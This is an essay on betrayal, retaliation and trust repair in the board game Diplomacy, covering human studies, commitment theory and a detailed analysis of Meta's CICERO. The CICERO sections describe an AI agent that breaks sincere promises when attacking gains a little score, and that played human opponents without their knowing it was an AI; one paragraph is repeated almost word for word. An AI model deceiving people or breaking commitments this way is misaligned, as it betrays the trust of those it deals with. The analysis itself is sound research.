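# Betrayal, grudges and trust repair among AI agents playing Diplomacy

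## What is Diplomacy, and why do its players betray each other?

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe just before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and released it commercially in 1959. The game uses no dice. Players spend most of their time negotiating alliances and trading promises of help, then write secret orders for their armies and fleets. The rules don't bind them to their promises, and players call an attack on an ally a "stab".

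That makes the game useful to researchers studying how an AI agent deals with partners whose promises it cannot enforce. Meta's CICERO played it against people in 2022, and language models have played tournaments against each other since 2025. An agent that keeps a promise, or turns on a player who broke one, may have something that works like loyalty or anger and persists even when it hurts the agent's position. Or it may be recalculating each turn which move benefits it most. Distinguishing the two requires first knowing what the game itself rewards.

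### The rules

Each player controls one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres. Russia starts with four and the others with three each, which leaves twelve neutral. A power can maintain one unit (an army or fleet) for every centre it owns, and the first to hold 18 centres wins.

A game year has two turns, Spring and Fall, and each begins with a negotiation phase. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) allows half an hour for the first negotiation and fifteen minutes for each later one. Players "may say anything they wish", in private or in public, and even written agreements are not binding. Everyone then writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. Ownership of centres changes only after a Fall turn. That winter, a power with more centres than units may build new units, and a power with fewer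 must disband the extra ones.

A unit can hold (stay where it is), move to an adjacent province, or support another unit, giving up its own move to add its strength to that unit's attack or defence. A fleet at sea can instead convoy an army across the water.

Every unit has a strength of one, and each supporter adds one more. An attack on an occupied province succeeds only if the attacker's total is greater than the defender's. When the totals are equal, neither unit moves. An attack on a supporting unit cancels its support, even if the attack fails, unless the attack comes from the province into which that unit is giving support.

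Players can support each other's units, which makes alliances worth having. But support for a unit counts only if it matches the order its owner actually gave it. So a player who wants help has to reveal the true plan, and a partner who knows the plan is well placed to wreck it. Even the rulebook's example of a blocked move involves a lie. The Russian player tells the German player that a Russian army will leave Prussia, then keeps it there, and two German units are stuck behind it.

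Full-press Diplomacy is the ordinary game, in which players negotiate freely. In no-press Diplomacy, players send no messages, so they can show goodwill or hostility only through their orders.

### A betrayal at Trieste

Italy and Austria start the game as neighbours, with an Italian army in Venice next to an Austrian fleet in Trieste. *So, Why Italy?*, a player's article on the hobby website The Diplomatic Pouch, lists what to tell everyone at the start, whatever Italy really intends. The first line for Austria is "I won't attack you in the first move". Austria badly wants to believe this, because Russia is on its other side.

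Suppose it does believe it. In Spring 1901 Austria sends its Vienna army into Galicia, the province on the Russian border, with support from Budapest. A single Russian army tries for the same province and fails, two against one. Meanwhile Italy moves its Venice army north into Tyrolia and brings its Rome army up to Venice. Tyrolia is Austrian soil, though it has no supply centre, so Italy needs a story. The army, Italy explains, is on its way to Bohemia, where it can help Austria hold Galicia. Italy repeats its promise of peace, and the Fall orders come out like this:

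| Power | Orders in Fall 1901 | Strength and result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Army in Venice moves to Trieste; army in Tyrolia supports it | 2: takes Trieste |
| Austria | Fleet in Trieste holds | 1: has to retreat |
| Russia | Army in Warsaw moves to Galicia; army in Ukraine supports it | 2: fails |
| Austria | Army in Galicia holds; army in Budapest supports it | 2: keeps Galicia |

The Austrian fleet can retreat to Albania, but Austria now has three units and only two centres, so it must disband one. Italy has gained a centre and can build a new unit. Even if Austria disbands the fleet and keeps both armies, it could lose Galicia to Russia next spring, because an Italian attack from Trieste on Budapest would cut the support that Galicia depends on.

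Believing Italy's promise hurt Austria. Its army in Budapest could have supported Trieste instead, and the Italian attack would have met an equal force and failed. But Galicia would then have faced two Russian units alone. Austria could protect only one of the two, and it chose Galicia because Italy had promised peace and Russia had not.

This is a standard way to open the game. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Shortcuts* describes it as the most popular Italian opening, and notes that the army in Tyrolia might also go for Vienna or Munich, which gives Italy an innocent explanation for the move. A suspicious Austria can counter it. According to The Diplomatic Pouch's guide to playing Italy, Austria sends its Trieste fleet towards Venice in about 23% of games, which strands the army in Tyrolia, and moves from Vienna to Tyrolia in about 7%, which blocks both Italian armies. But either move uses up a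 turn that Austria could have spent on Russia or the Balkans.

### Why alliances break

All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. A power with three or four units spread over several borders usually needs a neighbour's help, which makes refusing all alliances a poor plan. But alliance promises are not binding, and because all orders are revealed at once, neither ally can wait to see whether the other has kept its word. Austria, for example, learned of the attack on Trieste only after it had happened.

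The winning condition also encourages betrayal, because a player needs 18 of the 34 centres to win and two allies can't both hold a majority. Players usually take the neutral centres within the first few moves, and after that they can gain centres only by taking them from each other. An ally's centres are often the closest and may be thinly guarded. The surviving players can instead agree to share a draw, and around half of all games end that way. The temptation to betray therefore depends on how much more a player values an outright win than a shared draw.

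The temptation to betray an ally tends to grow as the game goes on. A stab in 1901 gains one of the 18 centres a player needs to win, leaves the victim years to retaliate, and shows the other five players that the attacker breaks agreements. Near the end, a stab may gain the last centre or two and finish the game before anyone can respond. Andrew Goff, a player who co-wrote Meta's paper on CICERO, advises creating a chance to win first and only then looking for the stab. PlayDiplomacy's *Lecture #10* also points out that as units advance, powers acquire new neighbours and face new threats, so an alliance that suited both sides in 1901 may no longer suit either.

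Potential victims can follow the same reasoning. The Diplomatic Pouch's *The Game of Diplomacy* describes a late position in which England is barely holding its last defensive line and Russia must betray Italy to win. The article argues that Italy would have to reach an agreement with England very quickly. The prospect of a betrayal can therefore break an alliance before any betrayal happens. A fixed final turn, which the rules permit and many European tournaments use, makes this problem worse because everyone knows in advance that no one can respond to a betrayal on that turn.

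Many players meet again, so a stab on the final turn has consequences in the next game, which the account above leaves out. The Diplomatic Pouch's *To Stab or Not To Stab?* suggests that concern for reputation, both in the current game and in later ones, is perhaps the most common reason for holding back from a major stab. It also mentions players who never stab because they consider it ungentlemanly, and who it says rarely win. Players who protect their reputation are still calculating their own advantage over a longer period, whereas those who refuse to stab on principle come much closer to a commitment they keep even when it hurts them.

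Restraint can also be a tactic. Goff recommends telling an ally, afterwards, about the stab one could have made and didn't.

Etiquette among Diplomacy players discourages grudges. One novice guide on The Diplomatic Pouch advises the victim of a successful stab to praise the perpetrator and learn from it, and not to call him untrustworthy. Some players still take betrayal personally. Carter (2026), in *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator*, describes playing Turkey in a café game and contesting Rumania with Russia. The Russian player took it as a personal slight and loudly vowed to punish the betrayal, and Carter spent the first four game years confined to Turkey's starting territories. Turkey is also a natural target for Russia, so it is hard to say how much of this was revenge and how much was ordinary strategy. It is also hard to separate the two when artificial agents play.

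### How people lie and betray

Two studies give a human baseline, one for lies and one for attacks on allies. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Denis Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected twelve online games in which, during play, senders marked whether each message was a lie and recipients marked whether they thought it was. About one message in twenty was a lie. Recipients were bad at spotting lies, scoring about 22 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls with both missed lies and false alarms.

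Lies about moves were rarer still. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the lies in the same games by type and found that deceptive moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages. But Italy needed only one well-timed lie to take Trieste, and a long run of truthful messages would have made that lie easier to believe.

Betrayal is also different from lying. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lying, which means saying what one knows to be false, from breaking a commitment. An Italian player who sincerely promised Austria peace in the spring, then changed their mind and broke the promise in the fall, would have betrayed Austria without lying. A betrayal is deliberate if the player already planned to break the promise when making or repeating it. The paper notes that some top players deliberately deceive others without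 ever saying anything untrue. A player can also lie after a betrayal, for example by claiming to have typed the order wrong.

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) identified betrayals from players' orders, whether or not anyone had explicitly promised peace. They studied 249 games, with 145,000 messages, from two online platforms. Two players counted as established friends if they had supported each other repeatedly over at least three seasons, and a betrayal was such a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts, such as an invasion. The researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game, then compared the messages the players had sent while still on good terms.

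Future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than comparable players whose friendships lasted, which the researchers suggest may be overcompensation. They also used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims did. Just before the betrayal, betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while their victims became more polite and made more requests.

These signals are faint. A statistical model trained on them distinguished seasons of friendships that ended in betrayal from seasons of lasting ones with 57% accuracy, against 52% by chance. A second model, built to identify the season just before the last friendly act, reached an F1 of 31 out of 100. Niculae and colleagues put human victims at chance level in foreseeing betrayal, but that follows from how they built the dataset, because a player who foresaw the attack and struck first would not be counted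 as a victim.

Their figures also complicate the idea that betrayal gets more tempting with time. A friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, while pairs who had helped each other for ten or more seasons had a 23% chance of betrayal. I don't think this refutes the endgame argument, because how long a friendship has lasted is different from how late it is in the game, and the pairs who lasted ten seasons were probably well matched from the start.

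This does not refute the endgame argument, because how long a friendship has lasted is different from how late it is in the game, and pairs who last ten seasons were probably well matched from the start.

Players seldom repaired broken relationships. Friends were about five times as likely to become enemies as enemies were to become friends. A conflict two seasons old had a 7% chance of resolving, and one older than ten seasons had a 5% chance. Again the cause is unclear, since two powers at war have units on each other's borders and good reasons to keep fighting even without a grudge.

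Apologies may help a little. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Li, Ng and colleagues used a language model to label the messages in about 4,000 human games for eight negotiating tactics. Players who apologised for past moves tended to gain more centres that year (a correlation of 0.18), as did players who built rapport (0.20). But all eight tactics correlated with gains, and the correlations don't show which came first. An apology might win back a partner, or players might apologise after a betrayal has already gained them centres.

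## How does emotional commitment differ from calculation?

When an ally takes a player's centre, retaliating uses units and turns that the player needs elsewhere, and it may not recover the centre. A player who considers only future gains and losses may sensibly decide not to retaliate. But an ally who expects this has less to fear from attacking in the first place. Since 1960, several economists have concluded from this that anger and loyalty can benefit people by stopping them from pursuing their own interests.

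### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Some threats only announce what a person would do anyway, as when a shop warns a rival that it will match any price cut. Others are harder to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) describes a driver who threatens to bump any car that doesn't yield. The driver doesn't want to crash, even if the other car refuses to yield. The threat helps only if the other driver believes it, and someone who understands the threatening driver's incentives has no reason to.

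Schelling argues that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. A seller who knows the true value can hold out for more, so the buyer makes a public, enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see this and takes the $16,000, unless, Schelling adds, he is enraged enough to withhold the house out of spite. That exception matters because a buyer who expected spite would not have made the bet.

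Promises raise the same difficulty. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve wants to free his victim but can't be sure the victim won't inform on him. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have every reason to talk. Both would gain from a binding promise, but neither can find one. Schelling suggests that the victim commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then use it to blackmail him into silence.

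Most of Schelling's commitment devices are external, such as bets, contracts, agents with fixed instructions and bridges burnt behind an army. Diplomacy offers few of these. Two allies can sometimes place their units so that neither could attack the other this year, but either can move them back. Schelling also mentions a device available in any game, which is to pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage from carrying out a threat, though he thinks this is "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful".

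Two later economists built a theory of emotion on that remark. Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, proposed that emotions can bind people as a contract does. An angry person carries out a threat, and a grateful one keeps a promise, even when it is no longer in their interest. Robert Frank developed the idea at book length in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). As Collins (2012) summarises it, guilt keeps people from cheating when dispassionate calculation favours it, and anger drives them to punish cheats even when, by the same calculation, they would lose more than they gain.

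Frank opens with the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys, and a massacre that did the killers no good. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, the key to his theory is the difference between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books took Frank to be claiming that selfish calculators would chronically do much worse than impulsive, emotional people, and found this paradoxical. A small numerical example makes the claim less paradoxical.

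### What a vengeful reputation is worth

In this example, Austria and Italy are allies again, and Italy is in a position to attack. The numbers are the centres each can expect to hold at the end of the game.

| What happens | Italy gets | Austria gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep faith | 6 | 6 |
| Italy betrays Austria, and Austria lets it pass | 8 | 3 |
| Italy betrays Austria, and Austria retaliates | 4 | 2 |

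Once Italy has attacked, Austria gets 3 by letting the attack pass and 2 by retaliating, so a calculating Austria lets it pass. Italy can foresee this, so it attacks, which gets it 8 instead of the 6 it would get by not attacking. Austria ends up with 3.

Now suppose that Austria would retaliate in anger, even if it lost a centre by doing so, and that Italy knows this. Betrayal would leave Italy with 4 centres instead of 8, so Italy does not betray Austria and both finish with 6. Austria's willingness to accept 2 centres instead of 3 has gained it three centres, and it never had to give one up by retaliating.

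The threat of retaliation can deter Italy even if Italy isn't certain of it. If Italy puts the probability at *p*, it can expect 8 − 4*p* centres from betrayal, which is less than 6 whenever *p* is greater than one half. But Austria's vengefulness deters Italy only if Italy knows about it. If Italy mistakes a vengeful Austria for a calculator, Italy attacks, Austria retaliates, and Austria finishes with 2 centres, one fewer than a calculator would have had.

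A good bluff, however, deters betrayal as well as real anger does. If a calculating Austria convinces Italy that it would retaliate, it too keeps its 6 centres. You can therefore learn little about either partner from a long and peaceful alliance, because nobody finds out whether the threat was real until someone betrays their ally despite it.

Loyalty works in a similar way for promises. Suppose that each power could expect 4 centres without an alliance. Austria would then refuse to ally with an Italy that it expected to attack, because that alliance would leave Austria with 3. A reputation for loyalty gets Italy an ally and 6 centres, while a reputation for seizing every chance leaves it with 4. To stay loyal, though, Italy has to pass up two extra centres when the chance to attack comes, and it will attack if it recalculates at that point.

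For the theory to work, people must therefore be able to recognise a real disposition. Frank looked to involuntary signs of emotion, which are hard to fake. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, cite experiments in which people who blushed after doing wrong struck others as more trustworthy than people who didn't. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, likewise treat smiles and scowls as messages that others have reason to believe. Words may also help signal a disposition. *Credible Threats* (2025) sets out a theory in which a spoken threat changes what people expect, and so how frustrated and angry they become if the other side ignores it. In this theory, threats can have large effects where standard analysis predicts none.

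### Retaliation without anger

Retaliation often needs no emotion, because most partners meet again. Suppose now that Austria and Italy play repeated rounds, and in each one they choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 6 points per round if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 3 and the other gets 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma because, in any single round, each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

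A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until another player betrays it, then never cooperates with that player again. Let *d* be the probability of another round after the present one. Cooperating with a grim-trigger partner earns 6 per round, for an expected total of 6/(1 − *d*). Betraying it earns 8 once and 4 in every later round, for an expected total of 8 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good as betraying when *d* is one half or more.

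The victim doesn't have to be angry to carry out this punishment. Once Austria expects no more cooperation from Italy, it gets 4 if it stops cooperating too and only 3 if it continues. A player who stops helping its betrayer may simply be avoiding further losses.

Tit-for-tat is milder. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A partner who betrays once and then takes the punishment gains 2 points in the first round and loses 3 in the next, so betrayal is worth avoiding only if *d* is at least two thirds. This more forgiving strategy therefore requires a longer future to deter betrayal.

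Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players betrays the other by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 5.5 points a round instead of 6. After a second mistake, both can end up refusing to cooperate and getting 4 points each. McCullough and colleagues describe this "echo effect" and list strategies that avoid it, such as generous tit-for-tat, in which the player sometimes answers a betrayal with cooperation. When experimenters introduce random errors, these strategies draw more cooperation from human partners than plain tit-for-tat does. Diplomacy players also make errors, such as misreading messages and mistyping orders.

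Retaliation can also be worthwhile when it causes an immediate loss. In the first example, Austria loses one centre by retaliating, but gains three (6 rather than 3) if this persuades a later ally to keep its word. A calculating Austria should therefore retaliate whenever it thinks the chance of persuading that ally is more than one in three. Schelling made the same point about threats, that someone may accept a loss to teach the other party a lesson, and in Diplomacy five other players also see the retaliation.

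Experiments confirm that well-targeted retaliation benefits the person who retaliates. McCullough and colleagues report on five laboratory studies by Molm, in which pairs of people negotiated over 250 trials and could reward or punish each other. Pairs who punished in response to earlier punishment rewarded each other more often, and the partner who retaliated more benefited more. Pairs who punished regardless of what the other had done rewarded each other less.

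An agent that punishes betrayers may therefore be calculating well. A grudge and a sound deterrence policy can produce the same orders in the middle of a Diplomacy game, when years remain to be played and several possible allies are watching.

### When there is no next round

The two accounts differ when the players have no future dealings, as in a last round or between strangers who will never meet again. Austria then has nobody left to teach, so it faces the original choice between 3 and 2. A calculating Austria takes the 3, and Italy attacks because it knows this.

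A known last round can also remove the reason to cooperate in earlier rounds. If both players know that round ten is the last, each expects the other to betray it then, whatever happens in round nine. Betraying in round nine therefore loses them no future cooperation, so both do it, and the same reasoning runs back to round one. An uncertain ending prevents this. Diplomacy games usually have one, but tournament games with a fixed final turn don't. A single player can also be eliminated before the game ends. A power about to lose its last centre gains nothing more in that game by handing a rival the win, or by denying the win to the ally who betrayed it.

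People do punish in such situations. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum such as $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. McCullough and colleagues report that proposers offer about 40% on average. Proposers give about 28% when the other person can't refuse, so part of the offer is generosity and the rest is probably fear of rejection. Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, and in every one people rejected offers more often as the split became less equal.

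*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) tested costly punishment more directly, using a public goods game. Each player decides how much money to put into a shared pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the group. If there are four players and the pool is multiplied by 1.6, each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, so the group gains 0.6 units but the contributor loses 0.6. A selfish player contributes nothing and shares in what the others put in.

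Fehr and Gächter's subjects played six rounds of such a game without punishment and six in which they could pay to reduce another player's earnings. The experimenters formed new groups after every round, so nobody met the same co-player twice. People still paid to punish, even though only strangers would benefit if the target learned to contribute more. Contributions fell over the rounds without punishment and rose once players could punish. Sigmund (2007), reviewing this kind of experiment, describes contributions climbing quickly to almost 100%.

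Fehr and Gächter called the punishment altruistic because it helped the target's future partners. McCullough and colleagues think revenge explains it better. If people punished for the sake of future partners, they should punish less as fewer rounds remain, but several studies found no such decline. People also seem less willing to punish on behalf of others. In a one-shot experiment by Carpenter and Matthews, 90% of participants punished nobody outside their own group. The average participant spent about ten cents on punishing outsiders and roughly seven times as much on low contributors within the group.

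On either reading, people paid to punish and got nothing back, as someone with an emotional commitment should. Not every hostile response in a one-off game is such good evidence. When two people play a single prisoner's dilemma in turn, the second player almost always answers a betrayal with another, but a pure calculator would do the same, because refusing to cooperate earns the second player more whatever the first player did. Returning cooperation is better evidence of an emotional commitment because it costs the second player money.

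### Has evolution already done the calculating?

The most serious objection is that anger may itself be a product of calculation. McCullough and colleagues argue that revenge evolved as a deterrent. Our ancestors lived in small groups and met the same people repeatedly, so those who retaliated were exploited less and left more descendants. Natural selection therefore favored revenge where its benefits outweighed its harms, which had much the same effect as calculation but happened long before any particular person got angry.

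The pattern of revenge fits this account fairly well. Feuding tends to give way to courts once a state enforces the law and private deterrence matters less. In some experiments, victims retaliated more when an audience had seen the provocation, though other studies found no such effect. People also hold back when they risk a counter-attack. Diamond had students write an essay, which an accomplice harshly criticised. A day later the students could give the critic what they believed were electric shocks. Those who expected to change places with the critic afterwards gave weaker shocks.

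Forgiveness looks even more like calculation. McCullough and colleagues argue that it depends on the victim's estimates of how likely the offender is to do harm again and how much the relationship is still worth. People forgive more readily when the harm was unintentional or the offender tries to make up for it. In one study, the value people placed on a relationship predicted how quickly they forgave over the following 100 days, even after the researchers controlled for closeness, how painful the offence was and any apology. Chimpanzees, wolves and several kinds of monkey also reconcile more often with partners who are useful to them.

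If people take revenge less often when it would harm them more, and forgive more readily when they value the relationship more, how does emotion differ from calculation? The same question arises for an AI agent. Training might reward a model for retaliating when retaliation tends to benefit it, or the model might pick up the habit from human writing.

The distinction between emotional commitment and calculation is best drawn at the moment of choice. Evolution or training may have produced a disposition to retaliate because it helped on average, but an ally needs to know whether the agent, once betrayed, will reconsider and drop the retaliation if it no longer brings a benefit. McCullough and colleagues give the example of a driver who lashes out at another motorist he will never meet again. His anger may come from a system that evolved for deterrence, but it can't deter anyone here, so a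 driver who calculated from the facts of the case would drive on.

So the useful evidence comes from cases where the general rule conflicts with the best choice in the moment. On this view, Fehr and Gächter's subjects were following a disposition suited to repeated meetings, in an experiment that had none. This counts in favour of commitment, even if the disposition has a good evolutionary explanation.

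Emotion is one way to keep a player to a policy, but a commitment need not involve feeling. A player might work out before the game that a vengeful policy is best, then stick to it even when retaliating weakens their own position. When the time comes to choose, that player behaves like an angry one, and so does a software agent whose designers programmed it to punish betrayal.

Some economists would object that an angry victim is still maximising something. If revenge is satisfying enough to make up for a lost centre, the victim's true payoff from retaliating is higher than 2, and there seems to be no puzzle left to explain. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject Frank's game-theoretic model and ask how much of his theory can survive without it. Researchers studying behaviour, though, can set aside the victim's satisfaction and measure losses in whatever the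 game itself rewards. By that measure, Austria gave up a centre to hurt Italy, however much it enjoyed doing so.

Diamond's experiment suggests that human anger responds to incentives, because people held back when they expected to suffer for their aggression. It would therefore be unreasonable to require that incentives have no effect on an AI agent's commitment. Commitment is a matter of degree, and an agent may give up one centre for revenge but not three.

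### Five tests

Five questions help to tell commitment from calculation in an agent's behaviour. None of them is decisive alone.

1. Does the agent retaliate or stay loyal at a net cost? The cost has to include later rounds and the agent's reputation, since an apparent sacrifice may be an investment. A last round or a single meeting gives the clearest answer. In the example, a vengeful Austria takes 2 when it could have had 3, and a loyal Italy takes 6 when it could have had 8.

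2. Does the response persist when incentives change? An experimenter can raise the price of retaliation, remove the future rounds, or make the betrayer a valuable partner again. A calculator should change course as soon as the numbers do. A committed agent may soften, but it should go on retaliating or keeping faith for some distance past the point where this stops paying.

3. Is it aimed at the betrayer? An agent that becomes hostile to everyone after a betrayal may have concluded that alliances are unsafe, or may just be playing more aggressively. A grudge has a particular target. But a calculator also has good reason to distrust the player who attacked it, so it matters whether the agent merely protects itself or goes out of its way to do harm. McCullough and colleagues draw the same line when they exclude from revenge any avoidance that serves only to prevent a second injury.

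4. Can others foresee it? In the example, Italy holds back only if it thinks retaliation more likely than not. AI agents have no faces to give them away, so their partners have to judge from past orders and from messages, which a bluffer can write as easily as an honest player. An agent that retaliates without warning may well be vengeful, but it gets none of the protection that makes vengefulness worth having.

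5. Does repair take more than words? An apology costs almost nothing, and a betrayer has every reason to offer one. Even so, words often work on people. Schniter, who studies trust games, notes that strangers known to have breached trust often win it back with promises and apologies. McCullough and colleagues expect costly acts, such as repeated large benefits to the victim, to work better, and they cite studies in which admitting guilt without remorse or compensation made forgiveness less likely. An agent that resumes an alliance after a bare apology probably wasn't holding much of a grudge. If it holds out for more, the next thing to find out is what changes its mind. A calculator should come back once the betrayer no longer gains from another attack, with or without an apology, while an agent with a grudge may still refuse.

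## How did CICERO decide whether to keep its word?

Meta built CICERO to play full-press Diplomacy in English, entered it in an online league in 2022 and then published its design. Readers can therefore check whether anything in the design held CICERO to its promises or could have turned it against a player who betrayed it.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning module that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages to fit them. Meta trained both on games that people had played on the website webDiplomacy. It had 125,261 of these games, about 40,000 of which included conversations, totaling nearly 13 million messages.

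### From the board to a message

CICERO produced a message in five steps:

1. A model trained to imitate people estimated which orders each player was likely to give, using the board, recent orders and CICERO's conversations.
2. The planning module adjusted those estimates for each player's interests, then chose the orders that promised CICERO the best result.
3. It paired these orders with a set of orders for the player CICERO was about to write to. Meta called the pair an intent.
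4. The language model wrote a message to fit the intent.
5. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or seemed likely to damage CICERO's position.

CICERO planned again every time it sent or received a message. When the negotiation period ended, it submitted whichever orders it had planned last.

The second step was necessary because false messages could easily skew the imitation model's predictions. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which the model gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the model gave Belgium an 85% chance. People rarely send such thanks without a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence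 of one.

### The planning rule

CICERO's planning method, piKL, assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do. For each player *i*, it looks for a policy, meaning a probability for every possible set of orders, that maximises:

*U*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

- πᵢ is player *i*'s policy, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other players.
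- *u*ᵢ is the final score that player *i* can expect if everyone follows those policies.
- τᵢ is the anchor policy, which is the imitation model's estimate of how a person would play in *i*'s place.
- KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *i*'s policy departs from the anchor. It is the sum, over all sets of orders *a*, of πᵢ(*a*) log[πᵢ(*a*)/τᵢ(*a*)], and it equals zero when the two policies are identical.
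- λ sets the weight of that departure. A large λ keeps the policy close to human play, and a small one lets it chase the score.

If the other players' policies are fixed, player *i*'s best policy gives each set of orders a probability proportional to τᵢ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is *i*'s expected score from those orders. Because the other players' policies also change, piKL repeats the calculation for each player and averages the results until they settle.

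Suppose a partner has promised CICERO peace, but attacking would raise the partner's expected score by two percentage points. Based on the conversation, the imitation model gives a 90% chance that the partner will keep the promise and a 10% chance of an attack. With λ at 0.3, the chance of an attack is 11% under the formula, barely above the imitation model's 10%. With λ at 0.01 it is 45%, and with λ at 0.001 an attack is practically certain.

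CICERO relied on this calculation, so it trusted a promise less when its partner had more to gain by breaking it. It never classified a message as honest or deceptive.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced piKL and compared several values of λ in no-press Diplomacy. With λ at 0.001, the method scored about 5% better than planning without the penalty and predicted human moves more accurately. With λ at 0.1, it predicted them as well as pure imitation did and played much better. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) then replaced the single λ with a range of values. CICERO used six, from 0.001 to 0.3, in effect assuming that some opponents stick closely to human habits and to what they have said, while others choose whatever gains them the most.

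The expected scores came from a separate neural network, the value model, which Meta trained by having the system play against itself while keeping its play close to the human data. The value model took the board and recent orders as input, but none of the conversation.

### What a promise was worth

CICERO used a simpler rule for its own orders: it chose the set of orders *a* with the highest value of *u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), with λ at 0.003. A promise affected this sum only through τ. People who have just promised peace usually keep it, so after such a promise an attack looked less typical of human play and got a lower τ, which reduced its total.

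The penalty for choosing a move the imitation model rated unlikely was small. If the model rated keeping the promise nine times as likely as attacking, the penalty for attacking was larger by 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.0066. CICERO would therefore attack if doing so raised its expected score by more than about 0.66 percentage points. If the model rated keeping the promise 99 times as likely, the threshold rose to about 1.4 points.

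That is small under the league's scoring system, in which each power's score was the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Suppose CICERO has six centres and the other powers have 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4. If the game ended there, CICERO would score 21.4%. If it first took a centre from a power with five, it would score 28.5%. This gain of seven percentage points is more than ten times the penalty for breaking the promise in the nine-to-one case.

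Promises did have some influence. Brown and colleagues note that CICERO preferred orders consistent with its conversations when several options had similar values. It also compared only 35 sets of orders for each player, the ones its imitation model rated most likely out of about 60 candidates. It might therefore never consider a betrayal that no person would attempt after the same conversation. It could still consider other betrayals, because the imitation model had learned from people, who do betray their allies.

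CICERO could make a sincere promise and break it one turn later. Suppose it plays Italy and truthfully tells Austria in the spring that it plans no attack. In the fall, it plans again from the new position. It now attacks Trieste because taking it has a higher expected score than leaving it alone, and the difference exceeds the small penalty for going against the conversation.

CICERO's promises about later turns were even less tied to its plans, because it planned only its orders for the current turn. To save time, it took the later orders in an intent from a model that predicted what people would do. An offer of peace until next year was therefore based on a guess at what a human ally might do, not on a plan that CICERO had adopted.

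CICERO could also change its plan within a turn. If it promised England support and a message from Germany then made another move look better, it switched to that move. The component that timed its messages did not use its plans, so a change of plan did not by itself prompt CICERO to warn England.

### Forty games against people

CICERO played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The players had five minutes for each negotiation, and the games ended after the 1908 game year. Meta did not tell the players that one of their opponents was an AI. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but nobody in the league identified CICERO.

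CICERO's average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It came tenth on the full list of 83, which includes people who did well in the only game they played. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

CICERO ordered its units to support another player's about 6.9 times a game, as often as the people in those games did. Brown and colleagues also recorded the orders it would have given before any conversation, which included only 5.8 such supports a game, so talking led it to help other players somewhat more. But people coordinated better. In an average game, 3.5 of the attacks that a person supported, or made with another player's support, went ahead as agreed, compared with 2.6 for CICERO.

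### Could CICERO hold a grudge?

Holding a grudge requires some memory of who did what. CICERO carried the board, recent orders and the conversations from one turn to the next, but no running estimate of how trustworthy each player was. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it also did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the course of a game.

If CICERO held grudges, they most likely came from the imitation model, which learned from people, some of whom take revenge. After CICERO accused France of betraying it, the model might well have rated an attack on France as the typical human response. But the model could process only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and the oldest messages dropped out first, so an early betrayal could be lost from its input unless a player mentioned it again.

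Even if the imitation model had given revenge nine times the probability of peace, CICERO's orders would have changed very little. CICERO would have given up at most 0.66 percentage points of expected score to take revenge, the same small amount it would give up to keep a promise. It was therefore close to purely calculating, judged by whether an agent retaliates at a net loss.

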